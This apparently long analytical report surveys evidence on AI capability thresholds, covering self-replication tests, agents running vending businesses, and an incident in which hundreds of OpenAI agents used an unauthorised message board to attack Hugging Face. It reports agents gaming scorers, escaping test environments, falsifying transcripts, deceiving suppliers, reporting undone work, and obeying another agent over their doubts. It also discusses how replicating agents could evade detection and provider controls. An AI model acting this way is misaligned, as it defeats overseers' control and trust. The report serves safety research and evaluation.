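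Judgement might also improve suddenly. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, and it is hard to use where success is vague or takes months to confirm. But if someone found a good way to train judgement, companies could quickly put a lot of computing power into it. Mowshowitz expects somebody will eventually fix the ways these models fail and that a step change will follow. He doubts Anthropic's present tests would catch it in advance.

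Even steady improvement in models could suddenly change how people work. Suppose a researcher needs 20 hours to design a good test of AI ability and one hour to check a model's design. If one in 30 of the model's designs is good, the researcher is better off ignoring the model. If one in ten is good, using the model halves the time. Now suppose one in 50 is good, but the model checks its own designs first, approving 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Only about 16% of the approved designs are good. If the model approves just 1% of the bad ones, that share rises to 65%, and at 0.1% it is 95%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a fairly small improvement in telling good ideas from bad could make a model's ideas worth reading.

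METR's own ratings support the case for gradual improvement, because they rose from "clearly below" the bar to "borderline above" it in a year, as they would for an ordinary skill. Hall and Myers also cite a claim that AI's "experimental research taste", its ability to direct its own research, has doubled every three months since December 2025 and is now better than an expert's. This claim is hard to reconcile with METR's results unless the two measure different things. A computer can check some judgements, such as which of two experiments will turn out better. Researchers have started to test models on such questions, as in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026). Companies could also train models on these questions, which would give them the kind of steady practice in judgement that they have had in programming.

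Persistence can also make up for mediocre judgement, as Patel argued, at least where experiments take little time and computing power. Karpathy's agent could be wrong about most of its changes and still make progress. This stops working when each experiment needs weeks on thousands of chips, which is when a good researcher's judgement matters most. But as models get better at learning from small experiments, they should gradually be able to do more kinds of research by trial and error.

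AI systems also lack skills other than judgement, which weakens the idea that judgement is the last missing ability. *ResearchFlow-Eval* (2026) describes an "execution gap" in automated research projects that must support several claims. The medical-imaging agents failed partly because of ordinary engineering problems. Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 that the model was still far from able to substitute for the company's researchers and engineers. Owen (2026) used InnovationEval, a new test from Epoch AI, to address the question in the title *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, and the early answer was no. If several skills are still lacking and improve at different rates, people will probably hand over the work piece by piece.

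The gradual reading has better direct evidence about the skill itself, but that evidence is limited, because METR's two ratings cover one kind of task and come from the staff of one organisation. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. The threshold view is more convincing about the consequences. Research inside Anthropic had already sped up considerably, by METR's estimate, while people still made many of the important choices. Removing the need for those people could matter much more than the next small rise in a judgement score would suggest. To anticipate that change, METR would need to keep giving new models the same design task, mix in designs by its own researchers without telling the graders, and record how often the models' and researchers' designs are good enough to use.

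### How far each kind of work has come

Several tests became too easy before models fully had the ability the tests were meant to measure, so near-perfect scores on them rule out much less than low scores once did. In the clearest case, METR could no longer use its 38 hard tasks to put an upper limit on Mythos 5's ability, but still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

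| Kind of work | Year | Best result | Remaining gap | Has the test run out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle competitions (MLE-bench) | 2026 | Medals in 78% | Specialised fields such as medical imaging | Nearly, and leakage clouds the top scores |
| Research engineering lasting about a day (RE-Bench) | 2026 | Few of METR's tasks still defeat the newest models | How much time experts now need to pull ahead | Largely |
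| Rerunning a paper's code (CORE-Bench) | 2025 | 95% | Little | Yes |
| Reproducing a paper from its text (PaperBench) | 2025 | 21% on all 20 papers | 27% against 41% for people on three papers | No |
| Speeding up a small training run (Anthropic's test) | 2026 | About 34-fold | Results on full-sized models | Yes, at fourfold |
| Turning a raw model into a useful one (PostTrainBench) | 2026 | 23% | 51% for the developers' own versions | No |
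| Writing a whole paper (the AI Scientist) | 2025 | One paper good enough for a workshop | People chose the topic and the papers to submit | No fixed test |
| Designing tests of AI (METR) | 2026 | "Borderline above the bar" | No design that METR's staff found useful | No |
| Scoring philosophical arguments (METR) | 2026 | Below people | Reaching the human level | No |

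## Tests of autonomous replication

A replication test has a clearer pass mark than a test of research judgement, because a copy either runs or it doesn't. But a complete test would require releasing a self-copying program and letting people try to stop it, which no responsible tester would do. Researchers have instead tested parts of the ability separately, and more recently have combined some of them in tests on closed networks.

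The AI Security Institute divides autonomous replication into four pieces: obtaining money or computing power, obtaining the model's weights, setting up a working copy, and keeping it running. Suppose an agent needs all four, and succeeds at three of them 90% of the time but at the other only 5% of the time. It then completes the whole chain in under 4% of attempts. If the weak piece alone improves to 90%, the success rate for the whole chain rises to 66%, so in this case the agent gains the whole ability when it gains the last piece.

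However, not every route requires all four. An agent that copies a model anyone can download doesn't need to steal weights. A program running on stolen machines doesn't need to pay rent for them, and a criminal who launches one can cover its initial costs. These routes could open at different times, and a crude one could be available long before the version people fear most.

### Testing the parts

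In 2023, ARC Evals, the group that later became METR, tested agents built on GPT-4 and Claude on 12 tasks related to replication. The tasks ranged from finding a piece of information in a set of files to installing a language model on a server. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, though they made some progress on the harder ones.

Google DeepMind's 2024 tests of "self-proliferation", its name for much the same ability, gave more information about failures. DeepMind divided its tasks into milestones. It also estimated how much help its Gemini 1.0 agents needed by having a human expert choose the best of several actions they suggested at each step. The agents failed most of the tasks without help. But a newer model can need less help than an older one even if neither completes a task alone, so testers could detect progress before the success rate rises above zero.

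RepliBench followed in April 2025 and tested five models on 86 tasks in 20 families. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 families, and in nine when the Institute counted only the hardest versions of the tasks. A task counted as solved if any one of ten attempts worked, so a 7% chance of success on each attempt is enough to score 50% if attempts are independent.

An agent with only that chance at each of the four parts would complete the chain about once in 50,000 attempts. If it could try each part ten times before moving on, it would succeed about once in 16. Most of the real success rates were probably higher than 7%, but the example shows how much overall success depends on whether the agent can retry a failed step. An agent can usually repeat a failed installation, but it may not get another chance after being noticed.

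The models were good at renting computers and handling cryptocurrency, and had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money. They failed completely at the kind of identity check banks use, and struggled to get past realistic protections on model weights or to set up copies that would last. The Institute expected better image generators to make the identity check much easier. It also found that models sometimes avoided a task, for example by reporting work they hadn't done or refusing once they noticed the setting was simulated, so low scores didn't always mean low ability.

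Success on the AI Security Institute's simplified replication tests rose from under 5% in 2023 to more than 60% by mid-2025, according to BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards*. The Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, stresses that models showed these abilities only in controlled, simplified settings. The Institute had also not seen any model try to replicate without being asked.

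### From 6% to 81%

Palisade Research, an American non-profit, published the best-known end-to-end test in May 2026. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told agents to break into another machine, copy a model onto it and get the copy to answer a request. Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 6% of runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in 81%. Commentators often describe this as a year's progress, but Anthropic released the two models only nine months apart.

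Air and colleagues also recorded how far each run got, which shows where the improvement came from:

| Step | Opus 4 (May 2025) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took control of the machine | 36 of 36 | 37 of 37 | 35 of 36 |
| Then copied the model | 8 of 36 | 32 of 37 | 35 of 35 |
| Then started it | 4 of 8 | 26 of 32 | 34 of 35 |
| Then got an answer from it | 2 of 4 | 6 of 26 | 29 of 34 |
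| Whole chain | 6% | 16% | 81% |

All of these models could break in. Opus 4 failed mostly at copying the model. Opus 4.5 could usually make the copy but rarely got an answer from it. If it had managed that last step as often as Opus 4.6 did, it would have completed the chain in about 60% of runs instead of 16%. This is the clearest evidence so far that a model can become able to complete the whole chain once it can do the last step.

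Success was harder to predict for OpenAI's models. GPT-5 copied the model in 43% of runs but never started it. GPT-5.1, released three months later, copied it in only 26% and completed none of 85 runs. Four months after that, GPT-5.4 completed 12 of 36. Someone who followed the results for each step could have seen that only one weak step kept Claude from completing a run, but would have had little reason to expect GPT-5.4's result.

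The percentages leave out runs in which the model refused. Counting refusals as failures lowers Opus 4.6 to 72% and GPT-5.4, which refused more than half the time, to 15%. Leaving refusals out makes sense in a test of ability, since refusing a task doesn't show that a model can't do it. But the lower figures are closer to what someone giving these models the same instructions would have seen.

More importantly, none of these models copied itself. Their developers keep the weights private, so the agents copied Qwen3.5-122B, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in only 19% of runs when it tried the same task, so Opus 4.6's 81% success rate could not have continued into a second generation of copies.

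Among the smaller models, Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on a single high-end graphics chip, copied itself in 33% of runs. Another Qwen model never succeeded, but its successor, with the same number of parameters, succeeded in 13% of runs. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread through three more machines on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction.

That demonstration shows that a chain is possible, but not that it is reliable. Air and colleagues measured success rates over three generations only for Qwen3.5-122B, which succeeded in 19%, 9% and 6% of attempts. They started each generation from a copy that had worked. Without that help, a chain with one attempt per generation would get through all three about once in 900 tries. The later targets were different, so the falling rates don't show that copies get worse with each generation.

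### Why the rise was so steep

The Institute's scores took about two years to rise from 5% to 60%, whereas Claude's rose from 6% to 81% in nine months. The earlier arithmetic on compounding errors implies that longer chains come within reach later, but not more abruptly, so it doesn't support the idea that Claude's scores rose faster because slowly improving parts suddenly combined into a whole.

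In Palisade's test, the individual steps improved about as abruptly as the whole task. Success at copying the model rose from 22% to 86% in six months, and success at getting an answer from it rose from 23% to 85% in the next three. Much of the difference between the two slopes probably comes from method, since the Institute averaged many tasks of unequal difficulty while Palisade repeated a single task. Averaging can hide abrupt changes in individual tasks, as it can with METR's tasks.

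The rise was also roughly in line with general progress. If error rates had halved every 4.3 months, the pace at which METR's time horizons were doubling, the success rate would have risen from 6% for Opus 4 to about 33% for Opus 4.5 and 51% for Opus 4.6. The actual rates were 16% for Opus 4.5 and 81% for Opus 4.6, so progress was slower than the trend at first and then faster. The prediction is rough because it starts from only two successful runs.

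The starting rate also depends heavily on the set-up. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Pan and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-32B, a much weaker model than Opus 4, copied itself in 70% of attempts, compared with 6% for Opus 4. Pan and colleagues gave Qwen access to the second machine, but that doesn't explain the gap, because Opus 4 obtained access every time. The remaining work was similar in kind, though Opus 4 had to move a much larger model and worked in different software. Both studies are useful for comparing models within the same test, but neither gives a success rate that would hold elsewhere.

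### Weak targets and large files

Palisade deliberately made its targets easy to break into. Each had one simple flaw, no working defences and chips powerful enough to run the model, and the agent knew the target's address in advance. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle to replication in the outside world is probably finding machines that are both vulnerable and powerful enough, and they did not test this step. They expect harder break-ins to become possible as models improve. Agents at OpenAI got into a real company's systems in July 2026, although copying themselves was not the aim.

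Security experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* also doubted the practical danger because leading models are huge, and moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would look suspicious. One said replication is currently infeasible for a model as powerful as Mythos, and worried more about human attackers using AI. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, agrees that a current large model could not spread secretly, though better hardware and algorithms might change this.

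Air and colleagues answer that large transfers are routine wherever people work with AI models. They add that each copy takes 30 to 60 minutes to make, while companies typically need ten days to detect an intruder. The point about transfers is somewhat convincing, because machines that can run a large model tend to be in places where people move such files. The ten-day figure is less convincing because it is a median for intrusions in general, and defenders might be much quicker to spot a program that moves 119 gigabytes and then keeps an expensive chip busy.

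But a copy that lasted ten days could make 240 one-hour attempts. At a 6% success rate, it would leave about 14 successors, as long as suitable targets didn't run out. The supply of machines and the speed of detection would then affect the reproduction number far more than whether a model succeeds 6% or 33% of the time. The objection about size also applies less to smaller models. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded more often than a model more than four times as large, and Air and colleagues expect models of its size to fit on high-end consumer graphics cards.

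### Replication over a week, and on cheap devices

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. They built a worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer, around an open-weight model that runs on one graphics chip. They released it 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines with common security flaws. After seven days without human help, copies had reached 61.8% of the network on average, and in at least one run the chain of copies was seven generations long.

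In *Import AI 467*, Clark (2026) multiplies the worm's success rates at finding a flaw (about 80%), exploiting it (53%) and copying itself (88%) to get about 37% for a complete attack. Repeated attempts could reach more of the network than that, because other copies attacked machines that had resisted one copy. But a week of retries still failed to reach more than a third of the network, so some machines were probably too hard for the agent however often it tried.

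The worm depended heavily on specialised software that Guan and colleagues wrote around the model. The software divided the reasoning into small steps and supplied technical knowledge the model lacked, and Clark notes that it included ready-made tools for copying. Guan and colleagues argue that earlier tests underestimated small models by running them without such support. If so, an existing model can pass a capability threshold when someone writes better software for it, and testing each new model only at release would miss the change.

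In October 2026 Anthropic published a test of whether small models could spread without data centres. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them (Zhou and Freeman, 2026, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*). GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed a simplified version of the whole process. It reached all eight machines on a test network in four of five trials (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*).

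Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match this by the end of 2026. As in Palisade's tests, the weaker models could do most of the steps before they could do the whole task. But Zhou and Freeman left the target machines open to anyone, so their success rates are an upper bound. They also acknowledge, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted in Saxton, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, 2026). GLM-5.2 spread a separate model with 8 billion parameters, not a copy of itself, according to the Chinese news article *Claude团队又搞事* (华尔街见闻, 2026).

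Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the researchers' software launched the programs, that the programs were instructed to spread, and that even so the experiment didn't demonstrate what its headline claimed. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) also records the complaint that the controlling model ran elsewhere. These are fair criticisms of the headline, but they don't undermine the narrower finding that GLM-5.2 could combine steps that smaller models could only do separately.

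Cheap hardware is also slow. In a separate experiment, Anthropic's researchers split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 television boxes costing about $55 each. It produced 0.39 tokens (short pieces of words) a second, or 1,000 tokens in about 43 minutes. A population of such devices might be hard to eliminate, but each copy of the model would take hours to do work that a data centre finishes in minutes.

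Nolan reports that when small models left notes for later copies, success at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. Hintze points out that a model that copies its weights exactly cannot evolve, because every copy is the same. Notes give such copies another way to improve. A population that starts just short of sustaining itself might therefore become self-sustaining by learning from experience, without a new model or any change in the weights.

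### Copying instructions instead of weights

An agent can also reproduce without copying its model. Agents built on Claude or GPT consist of a model on the provider's computers and a small set of files: the instructions, any notes and the software that calls the model in a loop. An agent could copy those files to another computer and pay the provider, or another company, to run the model. The files might fit in an email, and almost any computer could hold them.

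This would avoid the steps at which the earlier Claude models failed in Palisade's test. Opus 4 took control of every machine but then usually failed to move or start a large model. It might have succeeded far more often in 2025 if it had needed to copy only its instructions. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 demonstration of the simplest form, in which a message spread between AI-powered applications by getting each one to pass it on. The applications' owners supplied the model.

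This shortcut makes the agent dependent on a provider, which can notice unusual activity and close the account, stopping every copy that uses it. Guan and colleagues built their worm around an open-weight model partly to show that an attacker could avoid such controls. Their design also mixed the two methods, since machines without a powerful chip held only the agent's software and sent their requests to infected machines that could run the model. Defenders who removed the powerful machines would therefore disable many weaker ones as well.

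A third way for a model to replicate is to train a new one, but this currently works poorly. Hintze used a small language model's output to train a successor. The training took billions of tokens and days of computing, and the successor acquired only part of the original model's knowledge.

How long an agent could keep renting a model depends mostly on money and accounts. Palisade's and Anthropic's tests give almost no evidence on this because they measured whether agents could set up models. In RepliBench, agents failed identity checks, but those results are from early 2025.

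### Earning an income and lasting for months

The parts with the least evidence are earning a steady income and surviving against people who want the program gone:

| Test | Money or computing power | Weights | How long it had to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepliBench | Separate tasks, with simulated services | Separate tasks, with varying protection | Separate short tasks |
| Palisade | Weak machines with suitable chips | Already at hand | Until the copy answered |
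| Guan and colleagues | Weak machines, some with suitable chips | Already at hand | Seven days, with nobody removing copies |
| Zhou and Freeman | Machines left open | A separate small model | Until the trial ended |

Air and colleagues estimate that the single chip Qwen3.6-27B needs rents for $1 to $2 an hour, or about $170 to $340 a week to run one copy continuously. Qwen3.5-122B needs two more powerful chips, which cost about $840 to $1,340 a week. An agent that rents legitimately must earn this much every week, plus the cost of setting up successors, while keeping its accounts open. Persuading a simulated person to hand over money once is very weak evidence that an agent could sustain that income. The end-to-end tests avoided this problem by letting agents take machines instead of paying for them.

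Survival is harder to test because short experiments provide little evidence about it. Suppose defenders find and remove 1% of copies each day, so a copy lasts 100 days on average. In a week-long test of ten copies, they would most likely remove one or none. The result would probably be the same if copies lasted 500 days on average. To distinguish the two cases, testers would need defenders who were really trying, and either hundreds of copies or many months.

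Inside an AI company, an agent might not need an income or stolen weights, since the company supplies the chips and the model. Wiblin, a podcast host, describes a 2026 METR study with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The study concluded that models could already start small rogue deployments, meaning copies running for purposes the company hadn't approved. Whether these copies survived would depend mainly on whether staff noticed them, since the company could switch off any it found.

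The companies best placed to run longer tests now have less reason to do so under their own policies. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic originally listed autonomous replication in its safety policy as a trigger for stronger safeguards, downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and removed it from the triggers in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer affects whether the company releases a model.

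## Agents left to run for a long time

The replication tests lasted a week at most, and none required an agent to keep earning money. Other experiments have left agents in charge of small businesses for months of real or simulated time. These experiments are the closest thing yet to a test of long-horizon planning.

### A simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), from Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents behave, put language models in charge of a simulated vending machine. An agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It must find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and have the machine refilled. The model sees only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, so it has to keep notes on anything older. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or sooner if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. Most runs took five to ten hours of real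 time, and the longest-lasting model, OpenAI's o3-mini, reached 222 simulated days.

Each day's work is easy, but it is hard to keep doing it day after day while earlier decisions about stock and cash limit what the agent can do next.

Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But the model made a profit in only three of its five runs. Its worst result was $476, less than it started with, and in at least one run it sold nothing.

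Collapses usually began when an agent assumed that goods had arrived on the morning of the supplier's expected delivery date, when they would actually come later that day. Its attempt to refill the machine then failed. A person would have waited a few hours, but the agents often treated the error as a crisis. One Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent decided to close the business, found that the daily fee was still leaving its account, and reported this to the FBI as a cybercrime. An o3-mini agent began describing its actions instead of taking them, and did nothing useful for its last 1,300 or so messages. Agents rarely recovered, though one Gemini 2.0 Flash agent realised hundreds of messages after giving up that its delivery had come, and went back to selling.

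Running out of memory doesn't seem to explain this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling, on average, 51 days after its history had outgrown the memory limit. Across nine models, the day memory filled up was barely correlated with the day sales stopped. Nine averages are too few to rule out a connection, but the misread delivery dates explain many of the failures without one.

Small daily risks compound over a long run, as they do over the steps of any long task. If an agent has a 1% chance of going off course on each simulated day and never recovers, only about 3% of its runs will stay on course for a simulated year, compared with about 69% if the daily chance is 0.1%.

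### The latest models

A second version of the test covers a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* leaderboard with an average final balance of $15,515, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. The margins of error for the top five models were between 7% and 19% of their averages. In the original test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's worst run was worth about a fifth of its average. The two tests are too different for an exact comparison, but the best agents now seem to keep the business running fairly consistently.

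GPT-6 Astra made 61% more than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. This jump in earnings may exaggerate the difference in skill, because an agent that bargains well early on has more to invest later. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page, Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could make about $63,000, four times what GPT-6 Astra earned.

Newer models don't always do better. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235, 17% less than Opus 5. Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th, although it is one of the two models that lead Epoch AI's capabilities index. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news article, gives a likely reason. Fable 5.2 identified the task as a test and recalled the paper describing the test. It treated bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers as possible traps, and it placed orders too small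 to get wholesale prices.

Dishonesty affects the scores too, so a final balance depends on much more than an agent's ability to stick to a plan. Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 all deceived suppliers, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. *AutoVend* (2026), which describes a newer vending test spread over several sites, points out more generally that final outcomes reveal little about why agents succeed or fail.

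### A real shop

In spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, consisting of a small fridge, some baskets and a self-checkout. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the agent, nicknamed Claudius, found suppliers for unusual requests but lost money. It passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a while it told customers to send money to an account that didn't exist.

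The failure most relevant to long-horizon planning was that Claudius could make a sensible plan but couldn't keep to it. An employee pointed out that nearly all of Claudius's customers qualified for its staff discount. Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

In a stranger episode, Claudius promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. It returned to normal after inventing a meeting with Anthropic's security team that explained the confusion. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode.

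By December 2025 the shop was doing much better. Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reports that weeks with losses had largely disappeared and that Claudius had opened branches in New York and London. Anthropic had replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It had also given Claudius a customer database, a web browser, reminders, and a record of what each item had cost.

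Since all of this changed over the same period, we can't tell from the profits how much came from the better model. Anthropic says one of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to research prices and delivery times before quoting them to a customer. Adding a second agent as chief executive helped much less. The second agent cut discounts by about 80%, but it tripled refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses. The job may also have become easier, because Anthropic's staff had begun to tire of pressing for deals.

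The tools and procedures probably account for much of the improvement, since a rule or a written record can prevent several of the original mistakes. A fair test would have been to run Sonnet 3.7 in the improved shop, or Sonnet 4.5 in the old one. Vending-Bench gives every model the same tools, and its results leave little doubt that the model also matters.

Claudius still coped badly with people who wanted to trick it. An employee had to stop Claudius and its chief executive from signing a contract for onions at a fixed future price, which American law has banned since 1958. When Wall Street Journal reporters tested a similar pair of agents, the agents spent their money on a PlayStation 5, bottles of wine and a live fish, according to Futurism. An agent trying to survive without an owner would face far more determined opponents than these.

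The sums have also been small. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counts seven machines with a little over $14,000 in total sales, before costs, and people still did the physical work. For Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon each started five online businesses at the end of November 2026, with $1,000 for each business and no human help. After 77 hours, all 15 had lost money, as Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first because it spent little, though it sold nothing. Three days is too short to judge a new business, and human founders might have done no better. But agents have still not shown that they can earn a steady income, which a self-supporting program would need.

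### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious known case of agents pursuing an aim for days happened by accident. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

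The agents were mainly trying to cheat on their test. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They had found another way to produce the right answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. According to METR, they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal solutions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that its version of the scorer did not check how answers were produced, so the attack did not improve their scores.

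The message board let the group keep pursuing an aim after any one agent's run ended. The agent that started it passed its work to another with the same task and a larger budget, which then handed out assignments to hundreds of others. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. METR thinks the group achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved alone. If so, a time horizon measured on single agents can understate what many agents can do together.

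However, the agents got in one another's way, and in the period METR studied they never found a general method of fooling the scorer. METR can't say how much coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them. Some agents refused to take part because they considered the attack unethical. One had similar doubts but dropped them when another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead.

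### Early signs

Single-agent scores alone would have given no direct warning, because they record whether one agent completes one task. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know about the attack while it was happening. Even after the news was public, the scale came as a surprise. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that one or two agents were earlier believed to be responsible.

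But there had been smaller incidents for two months. According to OpenAI, an agent in training left a note for other agents on 12 May, and later that month a team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access. In early July, heavy activity by agents brought down an internal service. The repair happened to wipe the message board, and OpenAI resumed testing before the people in charge of the repair understood what the agents had been doing. By 8 July the agents had a new board. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded earlier to some of these signals.

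Other companies had seen related behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* mentions that agents at Anthropic escaped their test environments to cheat, and that METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

OpenAI also looked back at a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible, and found that serious unauthorised communication had become more common as the run went on. The behaviour grew over weeks, while the attack went from an idea to hundreds of participants within about three days of the new board's appearance. This pattern is roughly what the threshold view predicts about consequences. It also supports the gradual view's claim that weaker versions come first, though here people saw them and didn't understand what they meant.

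OpenAI's own schedule had a lot to do with how fast the board grew. Many of the new members came from additional batches of agents that OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July, and activity fell sharply once a large number of runs ended on the 12th. Agents each drawing in others may also explain part of the growth.

Greater skill alone does not explain the attack. The main model was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, yet Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators. The investigators called the main model "highly persistent", which suggests that persistence mattered more than size, unless OpenAI had simply launched fewer Sol agents. In later tests, OpenAI also found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce a model's tendency to break into OpenAI's infrastructure more than 100-fold. Any threshold for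 this behaviour therefore depends on the set-up as well as the model.

### From cases to rates

Since July 2026, it has been clear from one well-documented case that hundreds of agents can organise an attack without human direction. The case doesn't show how often this happens or whether it has become more likely. METR analysed about 1,300 transcripts, all from agents that had used the message board, so they can't show what makes an agent join in. METR also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that it calls often unreliable, and about 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had falsified. OpenAI set the dates, and the questions it agreed with METR didn't cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.

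Counting incidents over time doesn't solve the problem. If one run in a million goes badly wrong, a company that goes from one million agent runs a month to ten million should expect ten incidents a month instead of one, even if the agents haven't changed. Closer monitoring would also raise the count.

In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported that attempts to get around restrictions or gain illegitimate access occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored, about the same as for Mythos 5. This rate includes only the attempts that monitoring caught, and two models are too few to show a trend, but Anthropic could repeat the measurement for each new model to see whether the rate rises smoothly or jumps. Even a rate of 0.01% would matter for agents left to run for a long time. An agent that produces 1,000 responses would have almost a 10% chance of making at least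 one such attempt, or less if the attempts cluster in a few runs.

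## Measured speed-up of developers and AI companies

AI companies mostly use agents under the supervision of their own engineers and researchers, who check the agents' work. AI can therefore speed up AI development long before any agent could do the whole job. Researchers have tried to measure this speed-up by timing developers with and without AI, and more recently by looking at how fast a company's models improve.

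### The developer trial and its follow-up

From February to June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers brought 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers estimated afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster.

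Those tools are long out of date, so the 19% figure doesn't describe current ones. But the gap between the developers' impressions and their measured times is still a good reason to distrust self-reports. It also complicates the idea that use of AI jumps once the gain passes zero, because these developers willingly used AI while it was slowing them down.

METR started a larger trial in August 2025 and published the results the following February, with data from 57 developers on more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

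METR considers these figures very weak evidence of how large the gain was, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join for that reason, and METR's cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably discouraged others. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them by hand. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take the developer 20 hours alone. Another completed none of the tasks for which METR had ruled out AI.

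For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand, and AI saves 10% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two. Over all ten tasks, AI saves 26% of the time. If the developer withholds the two tasks that AI does best from the trial, the measured saving is only 10%.

METR therefore thinks the true gain was probably larger than its estimate, and that AI was probably helping developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier. The bias also gets worse as AI improves. If a new model suddenly cut some tasks from 20 hours to two, developers would stop volunteering to do those tasks without AI, and the trial would miss much of the speed-up.

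One way around the problem is to give everyone the same task, as METR did in its fine-tuning pilot. Another is to survey people, a method METR (2026) calls flawed but useful. In its survey about AI use around March 2026, METR asked separately how much faster people worked and how much more value they produced. The distinction is sensible because someone can finish far more work without producing much more value.

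### Eight times as much code

Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company said the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

In a July 2026 note, METR suggested several ways a large rise in code could be misleading. AI might use more than twice as many lines to do the same thing. Much of the new code might be low-stakes work that nobody would have bothered with before, worth 5% to 20% as much as normal code. Researchers might also write some of it because working with AI is fun.

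If an engineer using AI produces eight times as many lines of code, but the AI's code is twice as long as it needs to be, the engineer gets four times as much work done. If three-quarters of that work is low-stakes and worth a tenth as much per unit as the rest, the value of the engineer's output has risen by only 30%.

The timing of the rise may be more informative than its size. According to Anthropic, the figure was constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026, when models began to work alone for longer. Both times the growth rate increased without a sudden jump, although each change came with a new way of using the models. METR's time horizons show much the same pattern.

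### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

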